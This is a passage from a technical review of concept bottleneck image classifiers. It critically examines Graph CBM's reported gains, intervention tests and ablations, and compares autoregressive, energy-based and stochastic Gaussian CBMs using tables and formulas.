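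On CUB, the choice of image encoder affects accuracy more than the graph does. Switching to a larger version of CLIP raised the post-hoc graph model's accuracy by 5.2 points, from 77.1% to 82.3%, while adding the graph raised it by 3.3 points. Xu and colleagues report that their model, with only 200 concepts, is more accurate than LaBo, a label-free CBM that uses 10,000 concepts for the birds. Needing fewer concepts is a practical advantage, but LaBo differs from the graph model in so many ways that the comparison is weak evidence about the graph's effect.

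### Accuracy with concept annotations

The gains are smaller when people have annotated the concepts. Each cell in the next table gives the result without the graph, then with it. AwA2 is a set of animal photographs with 85 annotated concepts. Concept AUC is the probability that an image with a given concept gets a higher score for that concept than an image without it, so 50% is no better than guessing. This is different from the AUC of an intervention curve.

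| Dataset and base model | Target accuracy (%) | Concept AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, standard CBM | 78.45 → 80.03 | 70.40 → 68.33 |
| CUB, concept embedding model | 80.86 → 81.11 | 61.34 → 61.53 |
| AwA2, standard CBM | 95.24 → 95.34 | 97.48 → 97.05 |
| AwA2, concept embedding model | 95.21 → 95.49 | 98.16 → 98.62 |
| CheXpert, standard CBM | 66.40 → 66.82 | 83.41 → 83.20 |
| CheXpert, concept embedding model | 66.73 → 66.93 | 77.93 → 78.27 |

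Only the standard CBM on CUB gains more than half a point in target accuracy. The two gains on CheXpert and the concept embedding model's gain on AwA2 are smaller than the standard deviation between runs of a single model, so they could easily be noise.

The graph also made the standard CBM slightly worse at predicting concepts on all three datasets. The drop on CUB is 2.1 points, roughly ten times the variation between runs. Mixing could cause this directly, as in the earlier example of the missed crown. Xu and colleagues respond that the graph is meant to improve target predictions and interventions, not to predict concepts better. But people read the predicted concepts to decide what to correct, so the 1.6-point gain in predicting species on CUB doesn't clearly make the model a better CBM.

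Concept AUC on CUB is low with or without the graph. Birds of the same species share concept labels, so a model that identifies the species correctly 80% of the time could look up its concepts in a table and reach a concept AUC of about 80% or more. Graph CBM reaches 68%, and the concept embedding model reaches about 61% with or without the graph. The models have evidently extracted much information about each bird that their individual concept scores do not reflect. Using relations between concepts should help recover some of it, but the latent graph did not do so for the standard CBM.

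### Whether message passing produces the gain

Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to message passing. A test of that would compare two models that differ only in whether concepts exchange scores. The models compared in the first table differ in at least one other way. Post-hoc and label-free CBMs have a linear final layer, while Graph CBM passes its mixed scores to a small nonlinear network.

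A linear layer adds up the evidence from each concept separately. A yellow crown can raise the score for one species, but the size of that increase can't depend on whether the belly is also yellow. A nonlinear network can represent that dependence, even if the graph has no edges. The baselines' final layers are usually sparse as well, which limits them further. If the post-hoc CBM does worse on flowers because of its final layer, replacing that layer with a nonlinear network could fix the problem without any message passing.

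They argue that extra capacity cannot explain the gains, because the graph adds only on the order of $k^2$ weights for $k$ concepts, most of those weights end up near zero, and the image encoder stays frozen. They leave out the final network, and the graph's size is not negligible either. With 200 concepts and 200 bird species, the three adjacency matrices have 120,000 weights before training makes them sparse, compared with 40,000 in a linear layer from concepts to species.

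An experiment with the post-hoc CBM comes closer to separating the effect of the graph from that of the two contrastive losses, because it trains the graph model with and without those losses. The next table compares the resulting accuracies with those obtained without the graph.

| Dataset | No graph | Graph without contrastive losses | Graph with contrastive losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 74.69 | 76.89 | 77.95 |
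| HAM10000 | 77.61 | 77.66 | 78.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.02 | 75.67 | 80.86 |

On CUB, the graph alone provides about two thirds of the gain, which fits Xu and colleagues' explanation. On HAM10000, the graph alone adds 0.05 points and the contrastive losses add the other 0.84. On CIFAR-100, the graph alone makes the model more than four points worse than having no graph. Xu and colleagues present this last case as a gain of over five points from the contrastive losses, which is true, but most of that gain only recovers the accuracy lost by adding the graph. They attribute the drop to the learned graph becoming very sensitive, without these losses, to the target labels and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

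The label-free CBM shows a similar pattern when the graph is trained with only one of the two losses:

| Dataset | No graph | Graph, loss on scores only | Graph, loss on concept vectors only | Graph, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 73.90 | 75.38 | 74.11 | 75.59 |
| Flower102 | 84.77 | 85.99 | 76.78 | 86.00 |
| HAM10000 | 66.76 | 62.87 | 65.10 | 67.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.16 | 59.49 | 62.97 | 65.96 |

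On HAM10000 and CIFAR-100, a graph with either loss alone does worse than no graph. On flowers, the loss on concept vectors alone costs eight points, while the loss on scores alone does as well as both together. So letting concepts exchange scores can easily hurt, and whether it helps depends heavily on the other terms in the training objective. (The same experiment covers CIFAR-10, but there its graph-free accuracy is 80.76%, compared with 86.40% in the main results. Depending on which table one uses, the graph adds either 3.9 points or 0.1.)

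Xu and colleagues also tried the contrastive losses on a post-hoc CBM without a graph, again on CUB, and found that the losses help mainly when the graph is present. They take this as further evidence for message passing. But the concept scores in a post-hoc CBM are fixed once the encoders and concept directions are fixed. If the scores were fixed here too, the losses could not have changed any prediction, and would have failed to help whether or not relations between concepts matter.

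Adding the graph to the concept discovery model (CDM) raised its accuracy on CUB from 73.53% to 77.16%. The paper suggests that the graph recovers information from the concepts that CDM filters out. In the same comparison, the post-hoc CBM with a graph scored 77.14%. The two base models are quite different, so their almost identical accuracy suggests that the parts they now share determine most of the result, but those parts include the final network as well as the graph.

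The most useful missing experiment would set every edge weight to zero, leaving each concept with only its own score and keeping the final network and everything else the same. This control is especially important because sparser graphs made the post-hoc model of Xu and colleagues more accurate on CUB, and a graph with no edges is the sparsest case.

### Whether the particular edges matter

Even if some message passing helps, the choice of which concepts exchange scores may matter little. Xu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 50 pairs of closely related bird concepts and used these as the edges instead of learning them. The resulting model reached 77.69% on CUB. The learned graph reached 77.14% in an earlier version of the paper and 77.95% in the revised results. Both differences are within the variation between runs.

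They conclude that learned graphs can match "ground-truth concept graphs", but a list of pairs from ChatGPT is not ground truth. They also describe the two graphs as containing different kinds of pairs despite their similar accuracy, so accuracy is not good evidence that either set of edges is right.

The ChatGPT graph has fifty pairs, which can involve at most 100 of the 200 concepts, so at least half the concepts have no neighbours and keep their own scores. Yet the model with this graph is three points more accurate than the post-hoc CBM without a graph. Either a few well-chosen edges are enough, or most of the gain comes from something other than the edges. Testing a graph of fifty random pairs would help to decide between these explanations, but Xu and colleagues report no random or shuffled graph.

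Researchers in other fields run this kind of test. *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a model that uses known relations among drugs, genes, proteins and diseases. Shuffling the edges while keeping each node's features reduced the model's score from 0.708 to 0.537, below that of simple networks with no graph, which is good evidence that the model depended on the actual relations. A similar drop from shuffling the bird graph would make it much more reasonable to treat its edges as meaningful.

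One study gives some reason to expect a smaller drop. In *Rethinking Structure Learning For Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) re-examined methods that construct or refine a graph to improve a graph neural network. In most cases, the improvement came from the pretrained representations used to build the graph, not from the graph itself. They did not study concept bottlenecks, where each node is a concept instead of an example to classify, so their result may not apply to Graph CBM. But it does show that a model with a learned graph can outperform its baseline for reasons unrelated to the graph.

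Xu and colleagues list 26 pairs of connected concepts from the label-free bird graph. Some pairs are nearly identical, such as "a red eye" and "red eyes", or "a raucous call" and "a raucous voice". Others describe related features, such as "white stripes on the wings" and "wing bars". But "blue wings" is also connected to "orange and black wings", which would rarely describe the same bird, and "a greenish back" is connected to "a hard, crystalline structure", which doesn't describe a bird.

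An odd concept like that can still affect predictions, because an image-text model scores every phrase, whether or not it makes sense for the picture. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes experiments that replace relevant concepts with terms from Wikipedia's article on Roman law or with random strings. At least one of the four image-text models it compares gave high scores to both relevant and irrelevant phrases. Two phrases can therefore have related scores, and an edge between them can help classification, even if the properties they name are unrelated.

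### Interventions that use the true class

Label-free models have no annotated values to use as corrections, so Xu and colleagues use a procedure they call Lazy Intervention. For each class $j$, it takes the average concept scores of the images that the model classifies correctly, $\bar r_j$, and of those it classifies wrongly, $\bar w_j$. The difference between them is a vector with one entry per concept:

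$$d_j = \bar r_j - \bar w_j.$$

When the model misclassifies an image whose true class is $y$, the procedure adds $d_y$ to the image's concept scores. If the test allows it to change only some of the concepts, it adds only the entries of $d_y$ for those concepts. The model then mixes the new scores and predicts the class again.

Suppose that correctly classified yellow warblers have an average score of 0.30 for "yellow crown" and misclassified ones 0.22. The procedure then adds 0.08 to the crown score of every misclassified yellow warbler, without anyone checking the crown in the pictures. It adds the same amount if a leaf hides the crown, or if the model scored the crown correctly and went wrong because of the beak.

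Choosing which vector to add also requires knowing the correct class, but a user who knew that the bird was a yellow warbler would have no need to correct its concepts. Because the procedure changes only misclassified images, it can't lower accuracy. The definition also doesn't restrict the averages to training images. If they include test images, the vectors contain information about the model's mistakes on the test set.

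The results on ImageNet show the effect for different shares of the concepts:

| Share of concepts changed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 77.49 | 86.42 | 89.53 | 92.05 | 94.61 |
| Post-hoc CBM with graph | 78.48 | 91.08 | 92.80 | 93.89 | 94.92 |

Changing a quarter of the concepts fixes 59% of the graph model's errors and 40% of the other model's. The difference in accuracy is largest then, at 4.7 percentage points, and shrinks to 0.3 when all the concepts are changed. This would be expected if the graph passes changes on to other concepts, since that helps when most concepts are still untouched and does little once the procedure has changed them all. Xu and colleagues also report an advantage for the graph on three other datasets.

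This is reasonable evidence that changing some scores has a larger effect in the graph model, but not that correcting one concept improves the model's predictions of the others. The vector already points from the model's mistakes towards the right class, so anything that amplifies it will tend to improve accuracy, even a graph with meaningless edges. The nonlinear final network may also respond more strongly to the same change than a linear layer does.

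Xu and colleagues use the uncertainty policy to choose the order in which to change concepts, but label-free scores are not probabilities, so there is no natural value at which the model is most uncertain. A difference between two curves could also partly reflect which concepts the policy selects for each model.

### Interventions on annotated concepts

The test for annotated concepts is closer to what a person would do. It changes only the predicted concepts that differ from the annotations. If the graph model did better on this test, that would mean it makes better use of true information about named concepts. Xu and colleagues report that it did better on both CUB and CheXpert.

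The test is still easier than real use, where a person who doesn't know which of 112 concepts are wrong has to check many that are already right. The test also uses uncertainty again to set the order of corrections, which could favor the graph model even if corrections did not spread to other concepts.

The clearest figures, apparently for CUB, come after the procedure has corrected every wrong concept, when the standard CBM reaches 91.22% accuracy and the graph version 96.91%. The gap is 5.7 points, compared with 1.6 before any correction. Spreading corrections through the graph can't explain much of this gap, since no wrong concepts are left to fix. More likely, the graph model's target predictor works better with correct concept values, as the independently trained model of Koh and colleagues did without any graph.

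An energy-based model (E-CBM), which scores combinations of image, concepts and target together, does slightly better still when every wrong concept has been corrected, at 98.00%. Xu and colleagues found that their graph model is more accurate when only a few concepts are corrected. The graph model also needs less computation after a correction, because it makes a single pass through the network, while the energy-based model searches for a new answer step by step.

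These tests measure whether the target prediction improves, but not whether correcting the crown makes the predicted belly color more accurate, which is the effect the graph is supposed to have. Checking this would only require comparing the predictions for the uncorrected concepts with their annotations before and after each correction. Correcting randomly chosen concepts would remove the influence of the uncertainty policy, and running the same trained model with and without its edges would show how much of any improvement depends on the graph.

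### Robustness to missing and noisy concepts

Xu and colleagues also claim that the graph makes a model more robust. In an experiment on CUB, they divided the label-free concepts into connected ones, which have at least one edge, and isolated ones, which have none. They then masked the same number of concepts from each group, or from the whole list at random, and measured target accuracy. In a second version, they added noise to the concepts instead. They used trained models in which the two groups were about the same size.

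Damaging connected concepts reduced accuracy less than damaging isolated or randomly chosen ones. The proposed explanation is that a masked concept can recover part of its score from its neighbours. Graph CBM's update does work that way, so "a red eye" could regain some of its score from its neighbour "red eyes".

But removing connected concepts may also do less harm because they are redundant. A model that loses "a red eye" still has "red eyes", and its final network can use that score directly, without the graph. Isolated concepts are more likely to carry information that no other concept provides. Training could itself produce this division. Mixing blurs a concept's score, so training may remove the edges of concepts whose exact scores matter for prediction.

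The concept list seems very redundant. In the masking experiment, accuracy stays between roughly 73% and 78% for every group, even at the highest masking rate of 50%. Noise does far more damage, lowering accuracy to near 40% in the worst cases. Unlike a masked concept, a noisy one adds wrong information, which message passing can spread to its neighbours.

Masking the same concepts in a model without a graph would help separate recovery through the graph from plain redundancy. If that model was also less affected by losing the connected concepts, redundancy could explain the result. The plots include a line for an attack on a "baseline", but the description of the experiment uses that word for random attacks on the whole concept list and doesn't mention a graph-free model. Masking both concepts in a connected pair would also help, because the model could then not recover either score from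 the other.

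## Predicting concepts in sequence or scoring them jointly

Graph CBM mixes the scores of related concepts but doesn't compute how probable one concept is given the value of another. Two older models are meant to do this. The autoregressive CBM of 2022 predicts concepts one after another, so each prediction can depend on the earlier ones. The energy-based CBM of 2024 scores whole combinations of concepts and target. Both now serve mostly as baselines for newer models. In a later rerun, the energy-based CBM gained much less from corrections than a hard CBM did.

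### One concept after another

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) wanted hard CBMs to match the accuracy of soft ones without the leakage. They attributed part of the accuracy gap to predicting each concept separately. For example, "fur" and "scales" are mutually exclusive, but a model that predicts them separately can sample an animal with both. A soft target predictor can learn that two probabilities of 0.5 mean "one or the other", whereas a hard one receives only the sampled combination of fur and scales.

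Their solution uses the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(c_j \mid x,\, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1}).$$

A separate small network computes each factor. On CUB, each network has a hidden layer of 50 units and receives the output of a shared image network plus the values of all earlier concepts. The last of the 112 networks therefore receives 111 concept values. The networks are nonlinear and can learn exclusions as easily as associations. Once the model has sampled "fur", the network for "scales" can output a probability near zero, whereas a positive edge in Graph CBM would raise the score for "scales".

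The annotations supply the earlier concept values during training, but at test time the model samples them. It samples a value for the first concept, passes it to the second network, samples again, and continues to the end of the list. Havasi and colleagues draw 200 complete concept vectors per input this way and average the target predictions.

### Correcting an early or a late concept

Suppose the model predicts whether a bird's crown, belly and throat are yellow, in that order. For one blurred photograph, let the probability of a yellow crown be 0.5. A yellow belly has probability 0.9 if the crown is yellow and 0.2 if not. A yellow throat has probability 0.8 if the belly is yellow and 0.1 if not. Before any correction, the probability of a yellow belly is 0.55.

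If someone confirms the yellow crown, the model fixes that value and samples the rest as usual. The probability of a yellow belly then rises to 0.9, and the probability of a yellow throat rises from 0.485 to 0.73.

Confirming the throat is harder because the model samples it after the crown and belly. Simply fixing the throat's value would leave the probabilities for the crown and belly at 0.5 and 0.55. Those are the correct probabilities under a do-intervention if we read the order as running from causes to effects, but a correction requires conditioning on the throat's value.

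Havasi and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. The model still samples the unknown concepts in order, but gives each sample a weight equal to the probability it assigned to the corrected values:

$$w_m = \prod_{j \in S} p\big(c_j \mid x,\, c^{(m)}_1, \dots, c^{(m)}_{j-1}\big), \qquad p(y \mid x, c_S) \approx \frac{\sum_m w_m\, p(y \mid c^{(m)})}{\sum_m w_m}.$$

Here $c^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th sampled concept vector, with the corrected concepts $S$ fixed at their true values. For a confirmed yellow throat, the weights work out as follows:

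| Crown yellow | Belly yellow | Share of samples | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 45% | 0.8 | 74.2% |
| Yes | No | 5% | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| No | Yes | 10% | 0.8 | 16.5% |
| No | No | 40% | 0.1 | 8.2% |

The probability of a yellow crown rises from 0.5 to about 0.75, and the probability of a yellow belly rises from 0.55 to about 0.91. The correction does change the probabilities of the earlier concepts, but only through an estimate whose quality depends on the samples.

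That estimate is likely to be worst where the model is confidently wrong. If only one sample in 100 contains earlier concepts that make a yellow throat plausible, about two of the 200 samples carry most of the weight. Correcting several late concepts multiplies each sample's weight by a factor for each correction, which can make the weights even more uneven. If the user corrects concepts in the model's order, every sample has the same weight and the problem disappears. But users have no reason to follow that order, and the uncertainty policy picks a different one for each image.

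The order also affects what the networks have to learn. *Selecting Optimal Variable Order in Autoregressive Ising Models* (2026) studies this in a model from physics, in which binary variables influence one another in pairs. Any order gives a valid factorization, but some orders make the conditional probabilities more complex and the samples worse. In the bird example, the throat network needs only the belly's value. If the order were crown, throat, belly, the belly network would have to use both the crown and the throat, because the probability of a yellow belly is 0.99 if both are yellow, 0.67 if one is and 0.05 if neither is. Perfect networks would describe the same distribution in either order, but networks trained on about 6,000 bird photographs may well do better with one order than another.

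### How the autoregressive CBM performed

Havasi and colleagues tested the model on CUB and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which rises as a patient's vital signs become more abnormal. Its 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", had no annotations, so the researchers defined the labels synthetically. In the table, concept accuracy is the percentage of inputs for which the model gets every concept right.

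| Model | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: score | CUB: all concepts | CUB: species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The autoregressive model performed almost as well as the soft model on the bird data and better on the hospital data. It also had the best intervention curves on both datasets, while correcting concepts made the jointly trained soft models worse.

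Longer training could account for some of the autoregressive model's large 13-point gain in getting all the bird concepts right, because this measure seems very sensitive to training details. A soft model trained independently has the same concept objective as the hard model, and both score 38.7% on the hospital data. On the bird data (CUB), however, the soft model scores 48.1% and the hard model 68.0%. Training length may explain much of that difference, since the soft model trained for 60 epochs (passes through the training data) and the hard model for 150. The autoregressive model trained for 200.

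Vandenhirtz and colleagues later compared the autoregressive CBM with a hard CBM, using a different image network and a linear target predictor. On CUB, it predicted 95.33% of individual concepts and 69.24% of species correctly, compared with 94.97% and 67.72% for the hard CBM. The 95.33% is an average over single concepts, so it isn't comparable with the 81.4% above. On CIFAR-10, with concept labels from CLIP, the autoregressive CBM was slightly worse than the hard CBM on both measures, with a target accuracy of 68.88% against 69.73%.

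Corrections still helped it more than they helped the hard CBM, but its target accuracy caught up with that of the stochastic CBM of Vandenhirtz and colleagues only after most concepts had been corrected. They attribute this late catch-up to independent training, which prepares the target predictor for true concept values. By then, few uncorrected concepts remain for learned dependencies to improve.

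On CIFAR-100, which has 892 concepts labeled by CLIP, the autoregressive model's intervention curve dips. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suspect this happens because the separately trained target predictor doesn't fit the noisy concept predictions. Joint training might help, but it would mean sampling the whole sequence at every training step, which they consider too slow.

Sampling is also slow at test time. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that inference on CUB took about 15 times as long as with a hard CBM, although training took about the same time per epoch. Havasi and colleagues had found training slower too, at 83 seconds per epoch on CUB compared with 51 for their hard model. On the hospital data, it took 173 seconds compared with 27, because the rest of the network is so small that the 22 concept networks account for most of the computation.

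### Scoring whole combinations

An energy-based model gives every combination of values a number, its energy, which is low if the values fit together well. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, a different group from the one behind Graph CBM, add up three energies:

$$E(x, c, y) = E_{\text{class}}(x, y) + \lambda_c \sum_{j=1}^{k} E_{\text{concept}}(x, c_j) + \lambda_g\, E_{\text{global}}(c, y).$$

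The class energy measures how well a class fits the image, and each concept energy measures how well a single concept fits it. The global energy measures how well the whole set of concepts fits the class, and it is the only term that can relate concepts to one another. Small neural networks compute all three from learned vectors. Each class has one vector, and each concept has two, one for "present" and one for "absent".

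Energies become probabilities through $e^{-E}$, so lowering the energy of a combination by 1 makes it about 2.7 times as probable. Once some concepts are known, the probability of the others and the target is

$$p(c_{\text{rest}}, y \mid x, c_S) = \frac{e^{-E(x,\, c,\, y)}}{\sum_{y'} \sum_{c'_{\text{rest}}} e^{-E(x,\, c_S,\, c'_{\text{rest}},\, y')}}.$$

This formula does not put the concepts in order. To illustrate, we can return to the three yellow parts, leaving out the target and assuming that the energies reproduce the earlier probabilities. The crown, belly and throat can form eight combinations. Confirming that the throat is yellow leaves four, with probabilities 0.36, 0.005, 0.08 and 0.04. After each is divided by their sum, the two with a yellow crown add up to a probability of 0.75, the same as with importance sampling. Confirming the crown instead leaves a different four, but the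 calculation is otherwise the same.

With 112 concepts, however, the sum has too many terms to compute. Even after a person has corrected 12 concepts, there are $200 \times 2^{100}$ combinations of species and remaining concepts. The model therefore searches for a combination with low energy instead. It lets every concept and class take values between 0 and 1, adjusts these values by gradient descent, and then rounds them. It needs this search even for an ordinary prediction. When a person corrects some concepts, it holds those fixed and searches over the rest.

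The search returns a combination of concept values, not the probability in the formula. With a confirmed yellow throat, the lowest-energy combination has a yellow crown and a yellow belly, and the search would return it whether its probability was 74% or 99%. The search may also stop at a combination that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere.

### The conditional probabilities it reports

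Xu, Qin and colleagues also use the energies to answer more general questions, such as how likely a Kentucky warbler with a black bill is to have a black crown. They derive formulas for the probability of a concept given a species, of two concepts together, and of one concept given another, with or without the species. For the black-and-white warbler, the model's estimates for 20 concepts have average errors below 0.01 compared with the true frequencies.

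We can learn little from these small errors about how a correction will spread. Xu, Qin and colleagues derive the formulas by multiplying the separate probabilities $p(c_j \mid x)$ and then averaging over images. This assumes that the concepts are independent given the image, as a standard CBM does, so the results describe only how often concepts occur together across birds in general. The probabilities for a single species are even less informative on CUB, where birds of a species share their labels and every true value is therefore 0 or 1.

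### How the energy-based CBM performed

The original results on CUB, in percent, include versions of the model with only some of its energies:

| Model | Individual concepts | All concepts at once | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 96.4 | 36.4 | 75.9 |
| Concept embedding model | 96.5 | 39.6 | 79.6 |
| Energy-based CBM | 97.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Concept and global energies only | 96.8 | 68.0 | 72.6 |
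| Class energy only | – | – | 82.5 |

The energy-based model gets all 112 concepts right nearly twice as often as the standard CBM, although it is only 0.9 points better on individual concepts. Its mistakes are concentrated in fewer images. The figures imply that images with any mistakes have about 10 wrong concepts each, compared with about 6 for the standard CBM. One would expect this from a model that predicts a consistent set of features, sometimes those of the wrong species.

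It isn't clear that the improvement comes from the global energy. For predictions, Xu, Qin and colleagues give it a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for each of the other two energies. With that weight reduced to 0.0001, the model still gets every concept right for 67.9% of birds, close to the 68.0% that the hard CBM of Havasi and colleagues reached with no dependencies. This comparison is rough because the image networks differ. Still, most of the improvement over 36.4% seems to come from something other than relations between concepts at test time.

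The species accuracy is more simply explained by the class energy, which compares the image with each species directly, without using the concepts, and is more accurate on its own than the full model. The full model therefore has the kind of side channel that Koh and colleagues warned about. Combining the energies does improve accuracy on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where the full model reached 34.3%, compared with 26.5% for the class energy alone and 17.5% for the model without the class energy.

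The side channel also weakens corrections. In the original experiments, the energy-based model had the best concept accuracy no matter how many concepts were corrected, though it started ahead and the measure counts the corrected concepts. But its target accuracy was lower than that of the standard CBM and the concept embedding model. Xu, Qin and colleagues attribute this to those models' strict bottlenecks, which let a few correct concepts change the answer more.

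Park reran the official code and reported the AUC of the intervention curves, with concepts revealed by the uncertainty policy. The next table compares these results with Park's hard CBM, which doesn't model dependencies.

| Dataset | Energy-based: before corrections | Energy-based: AUC | Hard CBM: before corrections | Hard CBM: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 69.66 | 86.27 | 67.26 | 95.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.56 | 75.28 | 68.82 | 81.91 |
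| CIFAR-100 | 37.56 | 33.30 | 38.02 | 45.15 |

The energy-based model starts ahead on two datasets but falls well behind on all three once corrections begin. On CIFAR-100, its average accuracy along the curve is lower than its accuracy before any correction, so correcting concepts made its predictions worse on average. On CUB, a likely reason is that the class energy still favors the species first suggested by the image. Poorly calibrated concept probabilities may also contribute, because the uncertainty policy uses them to choose which concepts to correct. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between a concept's predicted probability and how often it is present was 12.1 points for the energy-based model and 4.2 for the hard CBM.

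The energy-based CBM's best result was on a robustness test, in which Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds. It identified the species correctly in 58.4% of images, compared with 51.8% for the best standard CBM. Xu, Qin and colleagues took the standard CBM figures from Koh and colleagues' paper, so a different image network could explain some of the gap.

### What each design leaves approximate

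The autoregressive CBM can compute the exact probability of any complete set of concepts by multiplying one factor per concept. This makes it straightforward to train the model and to check the probability it assigns to the true concepts of a new image. The energy-based CBM can compute how much more probable one combination is than another, but an exact probability would again require summing over all combinations. Even in training, Xu, Qin and colleagues replace the sum in the global term with a sample of combinations.

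Both the autoregressive model and the energy-based model handle corrections approximately. The evidence that dependencies help is stronger for the autoregressive model, which beat a hard CBM both at getting all concepts right and at using corrections, but it needs many sequential samples for each answer. The energy-based model treats all concepts alike, but its search may miss the best combination and gives no reliable probability. Vandenhirtz and colleagues put a Gaussian distribution over the concept scores largely to avoid the autoregressive model's slow sampling, because a Gaussian has a direct formula for updating some variables once others are known.

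## A Gaussian over concept scores: stochastic concept bottleneck models

The stochastic concept bottleneck model (SCBM) of Vandenhirtz and colleagues treats each concept's score as uncertain and learns which scores tend to be wrong together. A standard CBM computes one score for "yellow crown" and another for "yellow belly". An SCBM computes a mean for each score, a spread around that mean, and a covariance between the two scores, which is positive if they tend to be too low together or too high together in the same pictures. If the covariance is positive and a person reports a yellow crown that the model had scored too low, the model probably scored the belly too low as well and can raise that score.

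### Random scores with a learned covariance

The model draws all $k$ scores from a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, and then draws each concept using its own score:

$$\eta \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x),\, \Sigma(x)\big), \qquad p(c_j = 1 \mid \eta_j) = \sigma(\eta_j).$$

The vector $\mu(x)$ contains the mean scores, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma(x)$ has their variances on the diagonal and their pairwise covariances elsewhere. The concepts are independent given the scores. But the scores are unobserved, so learning that one concept is present gives evidence about its score and, through the covariance, about the other scores.

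The model has two versions. The global version learns one covariance matrix for the whole dataset. The other, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues call amortized, computes a new matrix for each image, so "yellow crown" and "yellow belly" can be closely related in one photograph and unrelated in another.

Even with a global matrix, a correction affects some images more than others. Raising a score by 2 takes a probability from 0.38 to 0.82 if the score starts at −0.5, but only from 0.007 to 0.05 if it starts at −5. The model therefore still predicts a clearly visible white belly after someone confirms a yellow crown. Graph CBM has no sigmoid at that point to limit the effect of its mixing.

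### Training the distribution

Training should make the annotated concepts probable, which requires averaging over all possible scores. That average has no exact formula, so the model estimates it from $M$ random draws:

$$-\log p(c \mid x) \approx -\log \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \prod_{j=1}^{k} p\big(c_j \mid \eta_j^{(m)}\big).$$

Vandenhirtz and colleagues use 100 draws in most experiments. The model computes each draw as $\eta^{(m)} = \mu + L\,\epsilon^{(m)}$, where $\epsilon^{(m)}$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and $L$ is a lower triangular matrix with $LL^\top = \Sigma$. The network outputs $L$ directly, which guarantees a valid covariance matrix and lets training adjust the matrix by gradient descent. As Park points out, the resulting estimate of the annotations' log probability is biased. The logarithm of an average over a few draws is on average lower than the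 logarithm of the true probability, and more draws reduce this bias.

The target predictor is a linear layer that receives sampled zeros and ones, as in a hard CBM. Sampling all the concepts at once is fast enough to train the concept and target predictors jointly, whereas joint training was too slow for the autoregressive CBM.

A third term in the loss discourages unnecessary dependencies. It penalizes the off-diagonal entries of the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix:

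$$\lambda_2 \sum_{i \neq j} \big|\big(\Sigma^{-1}\big)_{ij}\big|.$$

A zero in the precision matrix means that two scores are independent once all the other scores are known. Suppose the crown's score has a correlation of 0.8 with the belly's, the belly's has 0.8 with the throat's, and the crown and throat are related only through the belly. The correlation between crown and throat is then 0.64, but their entry in the precision matrix is zero. The penalty therefore favors a few direct relations from which the others follow. (The formula in the original paper omits the absolute values, without which large negative entries would reduce the loss.)

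The per-input version uses $\lambda_2 = 1$ and overfits slightly without the penalty. The global version starts from a covariance matrix estimated from data and has no penalty, since varying $\lambda_2$ made little difference.

### Updating the other scores after a correction

If the scores of the corrected concepts $S$ were known to be $\eta'_S$, the remaining scores would again have a normal distribution, with a mean and covariance given by standard formulas:

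$$\bar\mu = \mu_{\text{rest}} + \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\, \Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\, (\eta'_S - \mu_S), \qquad \bar\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{rest},\text{rest}} - \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\, \Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\, \Sigma_{S,\text{rest}}.$$

The first formula shifts the means of the other scores in proportion to how far the corrected scores moved, and the second reduces the uncertainty about those other scores. Both need a numerical score for each corrected concept, but a person reports only that the crown is yellow, so the model has to assign a score, such as 1.6.

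Koh and colleagues set the score of a concept that is present to the 95th percentile of its training scores. In an SCBM, this can move the scores of other concepts in the wrong direction. If the percentile is 3 and the model already gives the yellow crown a score of 4, confirming that the crown is yellow lowers its score by 1. The covariance then lowers the yellow belly's score too, although the new information makes a yellow belly more likely.

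Vandenhirtz and colleagues wanted a rule that always moves the score in the right direction and never so far that the other predictions stop mattering. Their rule picks the scores that make the reported values most probable within a 99% confidence region around the original means:

$$\eta'_S = \arg\max_{\eta_S} \sum_{j \in S} \log p(c_j \mid \eta_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\eta_S - \mu_S)^\top \Sigma_{S,S}^{-1} (\eta_S - \mu_S) \le \chi^2_{|S|}(0.99).$$

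The left-hand side stays below the limit $\chi^2_{|S|}(0.99)$ with probability 99% if the scores follow the model's distribution. Two further constraints allow a score to rise only if the concept is present and to fall only if it is absent.

Suppose two concepts have mean scores of −1 and −0.5, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, and a person reports that concept 1 is present. The limit for a single concept is 6.635, so the first score can move by at most $\sqrt{6.635} = 2.576$ standard deviations. A higher score always makes "present" more probable, so the rule raises the first score by the full amount, to 1.576. The second mean rises by $0.8 \times 2.576 = 2.06$, from −0.5 to 1.56, and the probability at that mean rises from 0.38 to 0.83. The second score's variance falls from 1 to $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$.

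When a person corrects several concepts, how far each score moves depends on whether the corrections fit the learned covariance. Suppose the model gives two concepts a probability of 0.5 each, again with variances of 1. If their scores are uncorrelated, reporting both concepts as present raises each score by 2.15. With a correlation of 0.8, each rises by 2.88. With the same correlation, reporting one as present and the other as absent moves each score by only 0.96, because the positive correlation makes that combination unlikely.

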